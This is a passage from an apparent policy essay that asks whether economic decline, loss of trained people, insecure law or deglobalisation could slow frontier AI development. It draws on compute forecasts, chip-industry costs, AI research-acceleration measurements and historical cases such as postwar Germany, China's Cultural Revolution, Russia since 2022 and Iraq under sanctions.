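Whitfill and colleagues used their equation to forecast AI's time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. The time horizon is the length of software tasks an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take human professionals. Between 2019 and 2025 it doubled about every seven months, and the compute used in research also grew steadily. If both trends reflect the same process, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

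They tested one part of this on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but share the same methods. Time horizon rose with training compute roughly as the theory requires, although it levelled off somewhat among the largest models. The researchers do not consider this test decisive.

One forecast used OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. AI would then first reach a 50 percent success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 if compute kept growing at its old rate. An 80 percent success rate would come seven years later than under the old trend.

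OpenAI's spending never falls in this scenario, yet the delay is longer than after a single 90 percent cut. Slower growth adds to the delay every year, while developers can recover from a one-off cut. A general limit that slightly slowed world economic growth for decades might therefore delay AI more than a severe crash.

The model leaves out the possibility that AI systems speed up progress without more compute by doing the research themselves. Its forecasts hold only as long as compute, not the supply of researchers, limits progress. According to Ho, existing estimates suggest that this feedback loop could either accelerate or die out. As AI takes on more research, a shortage of money may matter less than the forecasts imply.

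### One training run compared with the whole industry

World output is about $120 trillion a year. The table compares it with the cost of AI at different scales, using $500 million as a round figure for the largest training run. The last column shows the same comparison if the world economy were a hundredth of its size and AI costs were unchanged.

| | Cost | Share of world output | Share if output fell to a hundredth |
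|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | $0.5 billion | 0.0004% | 0.04% |
| One-gigawatt data centre | $38 billion | 0.03% | 3% |
| All AI investment in a year | $1 trillion | 0.8% | about 80% |

The world economy would have to shrink about 2,000-fold, to roughly the size of Uganda's, before one training run took up the share of output that all AI investment takes now. Judged by the cost of the final training run alone, stopping AI by making the world poorer looks hopeless.

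The industry behind the run is much more exposed to a shrinking economy. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts American technology companies' spending on AI data centres at about 2 percent of American GDP this year. The largest of these companies no longer earn enough to cover their investment. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX all spent more than their operations brought in (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). They increasingly borrow the difference, and lenders can quickly stop lending in a recession.

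Frontier developers have some protection against a fall in chip production. OpenAI used only an estimated 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half in total (You). The rest ran other companies' models, recommendation systems and many smaller projects. If factories stopped delivering new chips, a rich developer or a determined government could take over chips from these users and still carry out a larger training run than any before.

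The chips may also last longer than their owners expected. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, raised its prices for two older generations by 30 to 50 percent in one quarter of 2026 (Thoelcke, 2026, *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*). The older of the two dates from 2020.

### Why chip production might stop instead of shrinking

So far the arithmetic has assumed that half the money buys half the chips. The best economic argument for the proposal is that this may not be true. Making advanced chips involves enormous fixed costs, which a company must pay however few chips it sells:

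cost per chip = fixed costs ÷ number of chips + cost of making one more

A leading chip factory costs about $20 billion, and its equipment is out of date after roughly five years, so the owner has to recover about $4 billion a year. If the factory can process 600,000 wafers (the silicon discs on which it prints chips) a year, the owner has to recover about $6,700 per wafer at full capacity. If demand falls by 90 percent, that rises to about $67,000.

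A wafer holds several hundred phone chips, so the fixed cost of each phone chip would rise from about $12 to about $120, enough to deter many buyers. A wafer yields only about 50 large AI chips, so the fixed cost of each would rise from about $130 to about $1,300, but this is small compared with the $30,000 that an H100 cost in 2025. AI developers could keep a single factory open even if nobody else bought from it.

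A smaller world economy would find it harder to support all the companies that supply a chip factory. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns using light of a very short wavelength. ASML took about two decades to develop them, and in 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC bought shares in the company to help pay for the work. In 2024 ASML spent about €4.3 billion on research and sold 44 of these machines, which is nearly €100 million of research per machine. If it sold only four, the same research would cost more than €1 billion per machine, though ASML also sells hundreds of older types of machine, which cover part of the cost. ASML depends on specialist suppliers of mirrors and lasers that have few other customers for their most advanced work.

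As fixed costs have risen, fewer companies have been able to pay them. More than twenty companies made the most advanced chips in the early 2000s, and only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still try to make them. This happened while the market was growing. If the market shrank, there might be no company left that could cover its costs, and production of the most advanced chips would end.

A simple calculation gives an idea of where that point might lie:

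smallest economy = fixed costs of the whole chain ÷ largest share of output that buyers will spend

If the chain's fixed costs are $100 billion a year and buyers will spend up to 1 percent of world output on advanced chips, the smallest economy that can support the chain is $10 trillion. That is about a twelfth of today's output and, adjusted for inflation, close to what the world produced soon after the Second World War. Both the fixed costs and the spending share are guesses. If governments thought AI important enough to spend 5 percent, a $2 trillion economy would be enough.

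Even below that point, existing factories could keep running for years, until they ran out of spare parts or people able to repair the machines. The owners of a finished factory have already spent the $20 billion, and they lose less by running it than by closing it as long as sales cover the materials, power and wages. A collapse in demand would therefore first prevent companies from building the next generation of factories.

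### Would deglobalisation end AI progress?

Chipmakers could lose the customers and suppliers they need if trade between countries broke down, as well as if the market shrank. *Dueling Lines*, a post on the discussion site The Motte, argues that such a breakdown would end AI progress. Its anonymous writer draws on Peter Zeihan, an author who predicts that falling birth rates will leave rich countries with too few workers and break up the world economy. The writer argues that AI as capable as humans requires advanced chips and large amounts of energy, and that no country could produce enough of both alone. The writer also thinks such an AI would solve the worker shortage, so the outcome depends on whether the AI or the breakup comes first, which the writer does not claim to know.

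The post gives no figures for how much a country could produce alone. China offers some evidence, because American export controls have cut it off from the best chips and from ASML's most advanced machines. It still makes AI chips, though Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide has been growing 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a 25-fold gap equals about three and a half years of growth.

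China's experience suggests that losing trade would push the largest countries back to worse chips rather than leave them with none. It is poor evidence for how a small country would cope, because China has a huge home market and its factories still use older foreign machines. Someone who could make only ten-year-old chips would get perhaps 14 to 54 times less computing per dollar, based on yearly improvements of 30 to 49 percent. That loss is serious, but a few years of growth or a determined government could make it up.

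The deglobalisation argument is stronger as a claim about the frontier. China's chipmakers have had foreign designs to imitate and foreign machines to study. If trade broke down everywhere, each region would have to pay for its own equivalents of ASML and TSMC from a smaller market, and further chip improvements might become too expensive for any region.

### The AI funding collapses of the 1970s and 1980s

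AI research has lost funding before. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that AI had failed to deliver what its supporters had promised, and the council ended support at most British universities. In the United States, a 1969 law required military research to have a clear military use. The Defense Department's research agency then cut its open-ended funding of AI, and around 1974 it cancelled a speech recognition project at Carnegie Mellon University that had received about $3 million a year.

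AI funding returned in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that followed rules drawn from interviews with specialists. Companies bought expensive computers built to run them, but the market for these machines collapsed in 1987 because ordinary workstations had become as fast and much cheaper. The Defense Department cut its AI spending again, and Japan's ten-year Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without reaching its main goals.

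Researchers kept working through both collapses. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the best-known account of backpropagation, the method developers still use to calculate how to adjust a model's parameters. In 1989 Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs used it to train a model to read handwritten postcodes. The LSTM followed in 1997. These projects needed a few people and an ordinary computer.

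Computers also improved enormously during those years, at no cost to AI researchers. Banks, engineers, offices and eventually households funded the improvements by buying chips. When AI became useful in the 2010s, it ran on graphics processors that companies had developed for video games.

The earlier collapses are therefore good evidence that a loss of AI funding alone does not end AI, but weak evidence about a general economic decline, which would also reduce everyone else's spending on computers. AI companies have since become the chip industry's most important customers, so a collapse in AI funding today could also slow how fast chips improve.

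### The market falls of autumn 2026

A recent sell-off in technology shares was a smaller test of the industry. On 29 October 2026 shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell almost 13 percent after disappointing results, and the next day the companies in the Nasdaq 100 share index lost more than $1 trillion in value. On 5 November they were on course to lose more than $2 trillion, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), with Nvidia down 9 percent and its competitor AMD down 15 percent. The Philadelphia index of chip companies' shares fell by as much as 11.2 percent, to its lowest level in more than six months.

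Investors worried about financing and whether AI would earn enough, but politics also contributed to the fall. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) linked it to the American elections two days earlier, in which voters had rejected data centres. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30 percent of the American data centre capacity expected in 2028. If training runs shrank by the same 30 percent, the delay would be about three to six months.

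The largest companies had not cut their investment plans when they reported results in late October. Amazon repeated that it would invest about $220 billion in 2026 (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Microsoft expected to invest about $170 billion and said its spending was lower than analysts had predicted because other companies had delivered late. Meta raised the bottom of its forecast range by $5 billion (EconoTimes, 2026, *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending*). But these announcements came before the fall of 5 November, and they covered a year that was nearly over.

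The evidence from after that date comes mainly from CoreWeave. Its shares had fallen 12 percent on 5 November, and its lenders were paying record prices to insure against a default. Within a week the company raised its revenue forecast, said it had rented out most of its capacity through 2027 and planned to borrow at least another $4 billion. According to the television host Jim Cramer, its chief executive told him that customers wanted ten times what the company could supply in 2027. When demand exceeds supply by this much, a moderate loss of funding reduces unmet demand before it reduces the number of chips in use. Thoelcke also mentions power, building permits and skilled workers as limits on construction, and a fall in share prices does not make any of them scarcer.

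Forecasts for later years fell. On 11 November the investment manager Stephanie Link said spending on data centres by 2030 might be $3 trillion to $4 trillion instead of the $7 trillion she had expected. If spending on training runs fell by the same proportion and then grew at its previous rate, frontier AI would arrive five to fifteen months later.

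## What would losing trained people and secure law do to AI development?

The proposal would make educated people and dependable law scarce, as well as capital. Losing researchers can damage a country's science for decades. But frontier AI needs few researchers, cuts to general schooling would take a generation to affect their supply, and AI systems have begun to do part of their work. Undependable law would have an effect sooner, mostly by making long-lived investments more expensive.

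### Dismissed scientists and bombed buildings

In April 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome officials, including university scientists. Universities lost about one in seven of their physicists and chemists and nearly one in five of their mathematicians. Some departments lost nobody, while the mathematics department at Göttingen, then among the best in the world, lost more than half its staff. Between 1942 and 1945 Allied bombing destroyed the buildings of some departments and left others almost untouched. Bombers could rarely hit a chosen building, so chance largely determined which departments were damaged.

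In *Bombs, brains, and science* (2016), the economist Fabian Waldinger used these two events to compare the value of scientists with the value of buildings. He followed physics, chemistry and mathematics departments in Germany and Austria from 1926 to 1980 and measured their output by articles in leading journals. Neither the dismissals nor the bombing depended on whether a department was improving or declining, so he could attribute later differences in output to the losses.

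| Loss | Fall in output at first | How long the fall lasted |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of scientists | 0.2 standard deviations | Still visible in 1980 |
| 10% of buildings | 0.05 standard deviations | Gone by 1961 |

A standard deviation measures how much departments usually differ from one another. If the effect was proportional, a department that lost half its scientists fell behind by a full standard deviation, enough to turn a good department into a mediocre one. At first, losing scientists did about four times as much damage as losing the same share of buildings, and the damage from losing scientists lasted more than 45 years.

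Losing star scientists was especially harmful, partly because their departments then hired weaker people. In *Quality Matters* (2010), Waldinger found that doctoral students in mathematics did worse after their departments lost leading professors, and fewer of them became professors. But he later found no fall in the output of the colleagues who stayed. The damage therefore seems to have come through training and hiring, which is why it lasted so long.

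A mathematician in 1933 needed little more than a library, and even chemists used equipment that was cheap by modern standards. AI researchers need compute for almost every experiment, so destroying their data centres would hurt them far more than wartime bombing hurt German scientists. West Germany rebuilt its universities during an economic boom, but in a worldwide decline perhaps nobody would have the money to rebuild.

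### Capability that moved abroad

Many of the dismissed scientists continued their work in other countries. Moser, Voena and Waldinger, in *German-Jewish Emigres and U.S. Invention*, studied the chemists who went to the United States. They compared American patents in the émigrés' research fields with patents in the fields of other German chemists. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31 percent in the émigrés' fields. It stayed high into the 1950s, according to a 2014 summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States*.

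The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow in America anyway, so the economists also used the fields of all the dismissed chemists, wherever they went. The Nazis did not choose whom to dismiss by looking at American industry. The economists again found a substantial increase.

Most of the increase came from new people entering the émigrés' fields. Inventors already working there did not become more productive. So a few experts can establish a field in a new place by attracting and teaching others. The émigrés did this even though American consuls were reluctant to grant visas and antisemitism made it hard to find a university post, as the same economists describe in a brief for the Cato Institute.

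A country that drives out its AI researchers would probably strengthen AI development elsewhere. America made a similar mistake with Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology. Officials accused him of being a communist and held him under partial house arrest for five years. In 1955 they let him leave for China, where he led development of its first missiles. If every country limited AI research at once, researchers would have no better place to go, but a single country without limits could attract many of them.

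### China's closed universities

China damaged its supply of educated people during the Cultural Revolution. In 1966 the government stopped university admissions and abolished the entrance examination. By 1970 the number of students had fallen by more than 90%. Universities then admitted workers, peasants and soldiers, whom local officials recommended mainly for their politics. The government restored the examination in late 1977, and about 5.7 million people competed for some 270,000 places.

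Student numbers passed their 1965 level in 1978, twelve years after the closure. Experienced researchers took longer to replace. China enrolled no graduate students between 1966 and 1977, and its universities awarded their first doctorates under a new system in the early 1980s. A student who entered in 1978 was unlikely to lead a laboratory before the 1990s. China also got help by sending tens of thousands of students and scholars to richer countries in the decade after 1978, and a worldwide limit would remove that help.

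Scientists who had trained before 1966 still did important work while the universities were closed or barely functioning. China tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and launched a satellite in 1970. Tu Youyou, who had graduated in 1955, led the team that extracted the malaria drug artemisinin in the early 1970s and later won a Nobel Prize for it. The government protected all three projects because it wanted the results. Closing the universities deprived China of much of a generation of scientists, but it did not stop the projects the government cared about most.

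### How few people do frontier research

The number of people who build frontier models is not public, but the author lists of technical papers give a rough idea. DeepSeek's main papers list about 200 people. Meta's paper on Llama 3 (2024) lists more than 500, and Google's on Gemini 2.5 (2025) more than 3,000, including many who worked on infrastructure or products. If about ten companies are at or near the frontier and each employs 200 to 3,000 of these people, the total is roughly 2,000 to 30,000.

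The UN's figure of 1,486 researchers per million people implies about 12 million researchers worldwide. Frontier AI therefore employs at most about one in 400 of them, and perhaps as few as one in 6,000. The work is also concentrated in a few companies. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba produced 42 of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted in 2025.

Such a small group would be easy to replace, because AI companies can pay far more than most employers and can recruit from neighbouring fields. Several of Anthropic's founders, including Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, trained as physicists. Even if general education declined so far that the world had only a tenth as many researchers, companies could still choose from more than a million, although the best of them might be less able.

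### Schooling, specialist training and migration

Cutting general schooling would take decades to reduce the number of frontier researchers. Suppose these researchers are evenly spread between the ages of 25 and 45 and retire at 60. If every university closed tomorrow and no new researchers joined them, all of them would still be working in 15 years, and half would be in 25 years. Closing only primary schools would take longer to have an effect, since children already past that stage would supply new researchers for another 15 years or so.

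Restricting the training of specialists would work faster. If universities stopped teaching machine learning to doctoral students, the supply of new specialists would fall within about five years. But companies could teach machine learning to physicists and programmers, and much of the skill of managing a very large training run can be learned only at a company that does one. The restriction would therefore have to cover companies as well as universities.

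Migration limits take effect almost at once, but they mainly change where people work. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell by 80 percent in the last year, according to Stanford HAI. American companies still lead, but the effect on them may take years to appear because they already employ most of the people they need. A researcher who cannot move to California may join a company in Beijing or Bangalore, which slows the American companies and helps their competitors.

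If a limit lasted for a generation, the world might lose skills that nobody had written down. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made this argument about nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They interviewed American weapon designers, who had learned much of their judgement by working with older designers and watching tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if everyone stopped designing weapons for long enough, anyone starting again would have to reinvent part of the skill. The same could happen in AI, but AI developers leave behind much more to learn from, including code, published papers and finished models, which people can ask how to train others.

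### Is AI replacing researchers?

A shortage of educated people would matter less if AI systems could do the research. Developers already use AI for most of their programming, but faster programming does not speed up progress by the same amount, because engineering is only part of research work and progress also depends on compute and data. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay that predates the latest measurements, estimates that AI made engineers about 1.6 times as fast but sped up overall progress by only 15 to 20 percent.

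METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a much higher figure. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, compute, staffing and AI use. They measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving on an index that combines many tests. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

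METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, without AI's help Anthropic would have been improving its models at only about 1.2 times the old rate. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. They also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

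The estimate is uncertain for several reasons. Other ways of analysing the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Most of the tests have clear answers, unlike much real research. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

Anthropic defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. A few days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models.

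*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested a narrower ability: choosing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. It gave AI models and 24 human experts eight AI research tasks. Each participant described experiments to the same coding agent, which ran them on one H100 chip, so programming skill made no difference. The best expert on each task needed 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, to reach a given score (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost $282 with the model and $9,123 with an expert.

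This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the quality of the models' final results has steadily doubled every 14.6 months. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half. They also found no truly new idea in any submission, by a model or a human. And they chose the problems for the models, although choosing problems is a large part of a senior researcher's job.

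Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant acceleration in its own work in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. People still had to guide or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One Gemini 4 model scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and investment. The following month, however, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

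These findings can all be true. METR and DeepMind both measured how fast models were improving, but at different companies and with different indexes, while TasteVal measured one skill on small problems. A company may also use AI to write most of its code without progressing faster, if its researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes coding agents as speeding up research but still uneven in what they can do.

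The measurements suggest that AI can already replace some research labour, at least at Anthropic, but they do not show that it can replace all of it. Even partial replacement weakens the case for restricting education, because if AI does four-fifths of the work, a company needs only a fifth as many people for the same amount of research. A general limit would then have to work mainly through compute. AI systems doing research need even more compute than human researchers do, because they run on it as well as use it for experiments.

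### How insecure law raises the cost of investment

An investor who fears that a government or a powerful rival may seize a project will demand a higher return. The increase is larger for projects that take longer to pay for themselves. Suppose investors want a return of r a year, the project lasts n years, and each year there is a chance p of losing it. The yearly payment they need is:

payment = cost × i ÷ (1 − (1 + i)^(−n)), where i = (1 + r) ÷ (1 − p) − 1

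The table applies this to an investment of $1 billion with a required return of 8 percent.

| Investment | Yearly payment if the property is secure | Yearly payment with a 10% yearly risk of loss |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips that last 5 years | $250 million | $334 million |
| A power station that lasts 20 years | $102 million | $205 million |

The risk raises the cost of the chips by a third but doubles the cost of the power station. Most of the money for a data centre goes on chips that soon lose their value, so insecure law might slow AI companies less than it slows the power companies that supply them. A chip factory is more exposed than a data centre because it takes several years to build and earns nothing until it opens. At the same yearly risk, its owner has a 73 percent chance of keeping it for three years.

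Chip factories also depend on suppliers that make parts for a single customer. Once a supplier has built special equipment for one buyer, that buyer can press for a lower price, so the supplier needs a contract that a court will enforce. Nathan Nunn (2007), in *Relationship-Specificity, Incomplete Contracts, and the Pattern of Trade*, found that countries with better contract enforcement export more goods that need such custom parts, and that enforcement explained more of the pattern of trade than physical capital and skilled labour combined. Advanced chipmaking is an extreme example of an industry that needs custom parts, such as the mirrors in ASML's machines.

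A state can avoid some of these problems by paying for the project itself, because it doesn't risk having its property seized by the government. It would still need reliable foreign suppliers if it used foreign chips. Its rulers may also mismanage the work, as Hymans found in weak states that tried to build nuclear weapons. A government that seizes an existing data centre can keep using the chips. Insecure law would therefore do more to prevent new construction than to stop companies or governments from using what they already have.

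### Russia since 2022

Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russia has lost skilled workers, access to foreign chips and much of its protection for property. In December 2022 the country's digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said that about 100,000 information technology specialists, a tenth of the total, had left and not returned, though most still worked for Russian companies. In *Digital traces of brain drain* (2023), Johannes Wachs tracked software developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. By November 2022, 11 percent of those who had listed Russia as their location gave another country, compared with less than 3 percent in similar countries nearby. Those who left had been more active and had worked with more colleagues than those who stayed.

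Western governments restricted chip exports to Russia within days of the invasion, and Nvidia stopped selling there. Some chips still arrived through other countries. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that an Indian drug company had sent Russia 1,111 servers of a type that holds eight advanced AI chips. That would be nearly 9,000 chips, with less than a hundredth of the computing power of Colossus 2.

Property also became less secure. The Moscow law firm NSP estimated in 2025 that the state had taken over about $50 billion of assets in three years. Foreign owners who wanted to leave had to sell at a large discount. Yandex, Russia's main internet company, was worth about $30 billion in late 2021, and in 2024 its Dutch parent sold the Russian business for a little over $5 billion. The central bank's interest rate was 21 percent for much of 2025, which made large projects expensive to finance.

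Russian companies have continued to develop AI, but they are well behind the leaders. In June 2022 Yandex published YaLM, an open-weight model with 100 billion parameters, one of the largest released at the time. Yandex had trained the model on 800 Nvidia chips that it bought before the sanctions. By 2025 the company was building one of its main models on Alibaba's Qwen. Sberbank, a state-controlled bank, released a 702-billion-parameter model that year and said it had trained the model from scratch. Russia is not among the seven countries and territories on Stanford HAI's chart of notable models in 2025.

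Emigration, sanctions and legal insecurity began at nearly the same time and made each other worse. Engineers left partly because of the war and the threat of conscription, and partly because their employers were losing customers and equipment. Sanctions made foreign investors want to sell, and the state then dictated the terms of sale. Because there is only one country to study and the three overlapped there, nobody can say how much each contributed.

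Russia might have fallen behind even without these troubles. Frontier AI has become several times more expensive since 2022, and Russia's economy is about the size of Italy's. South Korea, with a somewhat smaller economy and none of these troubles, is not at the frontier either.

The Yandex employees who left provide a partial comparison. Yandex's Dutch parent kept its foreign businesses and about 1,300 staff, renamed itself Nebius and began renting out AI chips. In September 2025 it signed a $17.4 billion contract with Microsoft, more than three times the price of the whole Russian business. Many of the same engineers could work on a far larger scale once they had access to chips, investors and enforceable contracts, which suggests that chips and financing were what Russia lacked most. Nebius does not build frontier models, so its success is weak evidence of research skill.

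## Could such limits be imposed and enforced worldwide?

Governments have often tried to limit another country's technical capability, and some succeeded for years. The enforcers were nearly always richer or stronger than the country they limited, and they did not limit their own capability. A worldwide limit would have no such enforcer, because it would apply to every country. The nearest precedent for a general limit is the Allied occupation of Germany after the Second World War, when the victors restricted a leading country's industry and research at the same time.

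### The Morgenthau Plan and the limits of 1946

In September 1944 Henry Morgenthau, the American Treasury secretary, proposed to prevent another war by taking away Germany's heavy industry, dismantling the factories of the Ruhr, the centre of German coal and steel, and closing its mines. Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill endorsed the idea that month in a memorandum, writing that they looked forward to a mostly agricultural Germany. The plan leaked to newspapers within days, the reaction was hostile, and Roosevelt backed away. Some of it survived in the army's orders of 1945, under which American commanders were to do no more for the German economy than was needed to prevent disease and unrest.

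The policy the Allies adopted was milder but still severe. At Potsdam in August 1945, the American, British and Soviet leaders agreed that Germans should on average live no better than other Europeans, excluding the British and Soviets. In March 1946 the Allied Control Council, through which these three powers and France jointly governed Germany, set limits for each industry. The plan, which appears in full in the American military government (OMGUS) report *A year of Potsdam*, reduced industry as a whole to 50 or 55 percent of its 1938 level. Germans could no longer make aircraft, seagoing ships, aluminium or radio transmitters, but they could make as much furniture, glass and pottery as their materials allowed.

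| Yearly output | Germany before the war | 1946 limit, all Germany | 1947 limit, American and British zones only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 19.2 million tons | 5.8 million tons | 10.7 million tons |
| Machine tools (reichsmarks) | 645 million | 74 million | 170 million |
| Passenger cars | 245,000 | 40,000 | 160,000 |
| Commercial vehicles | 59,000 | 40,000 | 61,500 |

The steel limit was a political bargain. According to Time, the four powers debated it for four months. The Soviet Union first proposed 3 million tons and Britain 12 million.

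### Control of research under Law No. 25

In April 1946 the Allies restricted research as well. The Control Council's *Control of Scientific Research* (1946), usually called Law No. 25, had different rules for applied research, which turns discoveries into products, and fundamental research, which looks for new knowledge:

- It banned applied research on military subjects and on a list of other subjects, beginning with nuclear physics and aerodynamics.
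- It allowed applied research on a second list of subjects only with written permission from the commander of the zone.
- It allowed fundamental research unless the work was military, or needed installations so large or unusual that they would also be valuable for military research.

The Control Council allowed only authorised establishments, including companies and universities, to do research. They had to register their research and technical personnel, file reports and admit inspectors. Penalties ranged from prison to, in serious cases, death.

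OMGUS explained that fundamental research was difficult to control and posed no threat as long as it stayed in the laboratory. Officials therefore concentrated on the steps between a discovery and a factory. This approach would be harder with AI, because an experiment that tests a new training method can also produce a usable model. The rule about large installations would carry over better, since frontier training runs need enormous data centres.

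Little direct evidence shows how well the law worked. The CIA's *Research Establishments* lists applications and reports submitted by laboratories in the American zone between 1946 and 1948, so at least some German scientists followed the procedure. OMGUS warned that success would depend heavily on the people who granted licences and investigated laboratories. Meanwhile, the victors were recruiting or removing German specialists for their own weapons programmes. About 1,600 went to the United States, and the Soviet Union took more than 2,000 in a single operation in October 1946. Part of Germany's capability moved abroad, as it had when chemists fled in the 1930s.

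When West Germany got its own government in 1949, the occupying powers kept the right to restrict research related to disarmament (Federal Register, 1949). Most of the restrictions ended in 1955. West Germany started its first research reactor two years later, and by the mid-1970s its engineers had built the world's then-largest power reactor, at Biblis. Ten years of prohibition delayed German nuclear engineering but did not destroy it, because the country still had its universities, physicists and large electrical companies.

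### Why the Allies reversed the limits on industry

The industrial limits lasted 17 months. In August 1947 the American and British governments replaced them in their own zones with a plan that allowed about as much industry as Germany had in 1936. They said in the *Revised Plan for Level of Industry in the Anglo-American Zones* (1947, reproduced in the archive German History in Documents and Images) that neither the two zones nor Germany as a whole could recover under the old limits, and that the rest of Europe needed German goods.

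Food was a large part of the problem. The two zones had at least 6 million more people than in 1936 and needed to import food, seed and fertiliser worth $1 billion to $1.25 billion a year. Before the war, two-thirds of their exports had come from metals, machinery and chemicals, the industries the Allies had cut most. Paying for imports without them would have required the unrestricted industries to export about 90 percent more, which the planners considered impossible. Until the zones could earn more, American and British taxpayers had to pay for much of the food. Former president Herbert Hoover, whom Truman had sent to study the problem, reported in March 1947 that Germany could become a farming country only if 25 million people died or left.

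The enforcers also stopped trusting one another. The 1946 plan had assumed that they would run Germany as one economy, but trade between the zones was poor, and the Soviet Union soon became the main opponent of the Western powers, who now wanted a strong West Germany on their side. The Western powers also disagreed among themselves. *The Western Allies on the Desired Level of Industry* (1947), a record in the same archive, shows that French delegates objected to the higher figures for machine tools and basic chemicals.

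Four victorious armies governed a defeated country with no army of its own, which is about as much control as an enforcer could have. They dropped the general limit when it became expensive for them, but kept the narrower limit on military research for eight more years. Under a worldwide limit, every government would impose the losses on its own people, so the pressure to reverse it would be stronger, and there would be no outside country to supply food in the meantime.

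### Iraq under sanctions and inspection

Iraq in the 1990s is a more recent case, and its weapons programmes did end. The United Nations (UN) Security Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. After the Gulf War, the Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and sent inspectors to find and destroy them.

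The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the American-led invasion of 2003, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. UN inspectors supervised the destruction of Iraq's large declared chemical stockpile, mostly between 1992 and 1994. Bombing had damaged many weapons sites, and inspectors demolished others. They also removed the last weapons-usable nuclear material by early 1994 and destroyed Iraq's main biological weapons factory in 1996. Import restrictions made it hard for Iraq to replace what they had destroyed.

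The trade ban impoverished Iraq's population by stopping the sale of oil, which had earned nearly all of the country's foreign currency. Together with the war, the ban cut output by more than half in 1991. The damage was severe, although the most famous claim about it, that deaths among young children doubled, was probably false. Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli (2017) concluded that the Iraqi government had manipulated the survey behind that claim.

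The poverty may still have helped end the weapons programmes. George Lopez and David Cortright argued in *Containing Iraq* (2004) that sanctions deprived the government of money for weapons and gave it a reason to accept inspection. By their figures, Iraq's military spending fell from over $15 billion in 1989 to about $1.4 billion a year in the 1990s.

Later events suggest that control over the Iraqi government's money and imports did more to restrain its nuclear programme than the population's poverty did. From late 1996 the UN let Iraq sell oil again, but held the money and approved what Iraq bought with it. Iraq sold about $64 billion of oil this way and living conditions improved, but the government did not restart its nuclear programme, even after the inspectors left in December 1998. Deterrence may also explain this, since American and British aircraft still patrolled much of the country.

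The enforcers were again rich outsiders. The inspectors included specialists from countries with nuclear weapons, who knew what a weapons programme looked like. Even after years of inspections in Iraq, a single medium-sized country, the American and British governments wrongly believed in 2003 that it still had banned weapons, and went to war. A worldwide inspectorate would have to avoid such mistakes in nearly 200 countries.

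### Cold War export controls and encryption

During the Cold War, Western countries restricted exports of particular goods instead of restricting a whole economy. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) began work in 1950 and eventually had 17 members, including Japan and most of NATO. It kept lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and civilian goods with military uses, such as computers and machine tools, that members agreed not to sell freely to communist countries.

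Each CoCom member licensed its own exports, and exceptions usually needed every member's agreement. CoCom had no treaty, inspectors or power to punish. It lasted 44 years because its members made nearly all of the best equipment, shared an opponent and depended on the United States for protection. They dissolved it in 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

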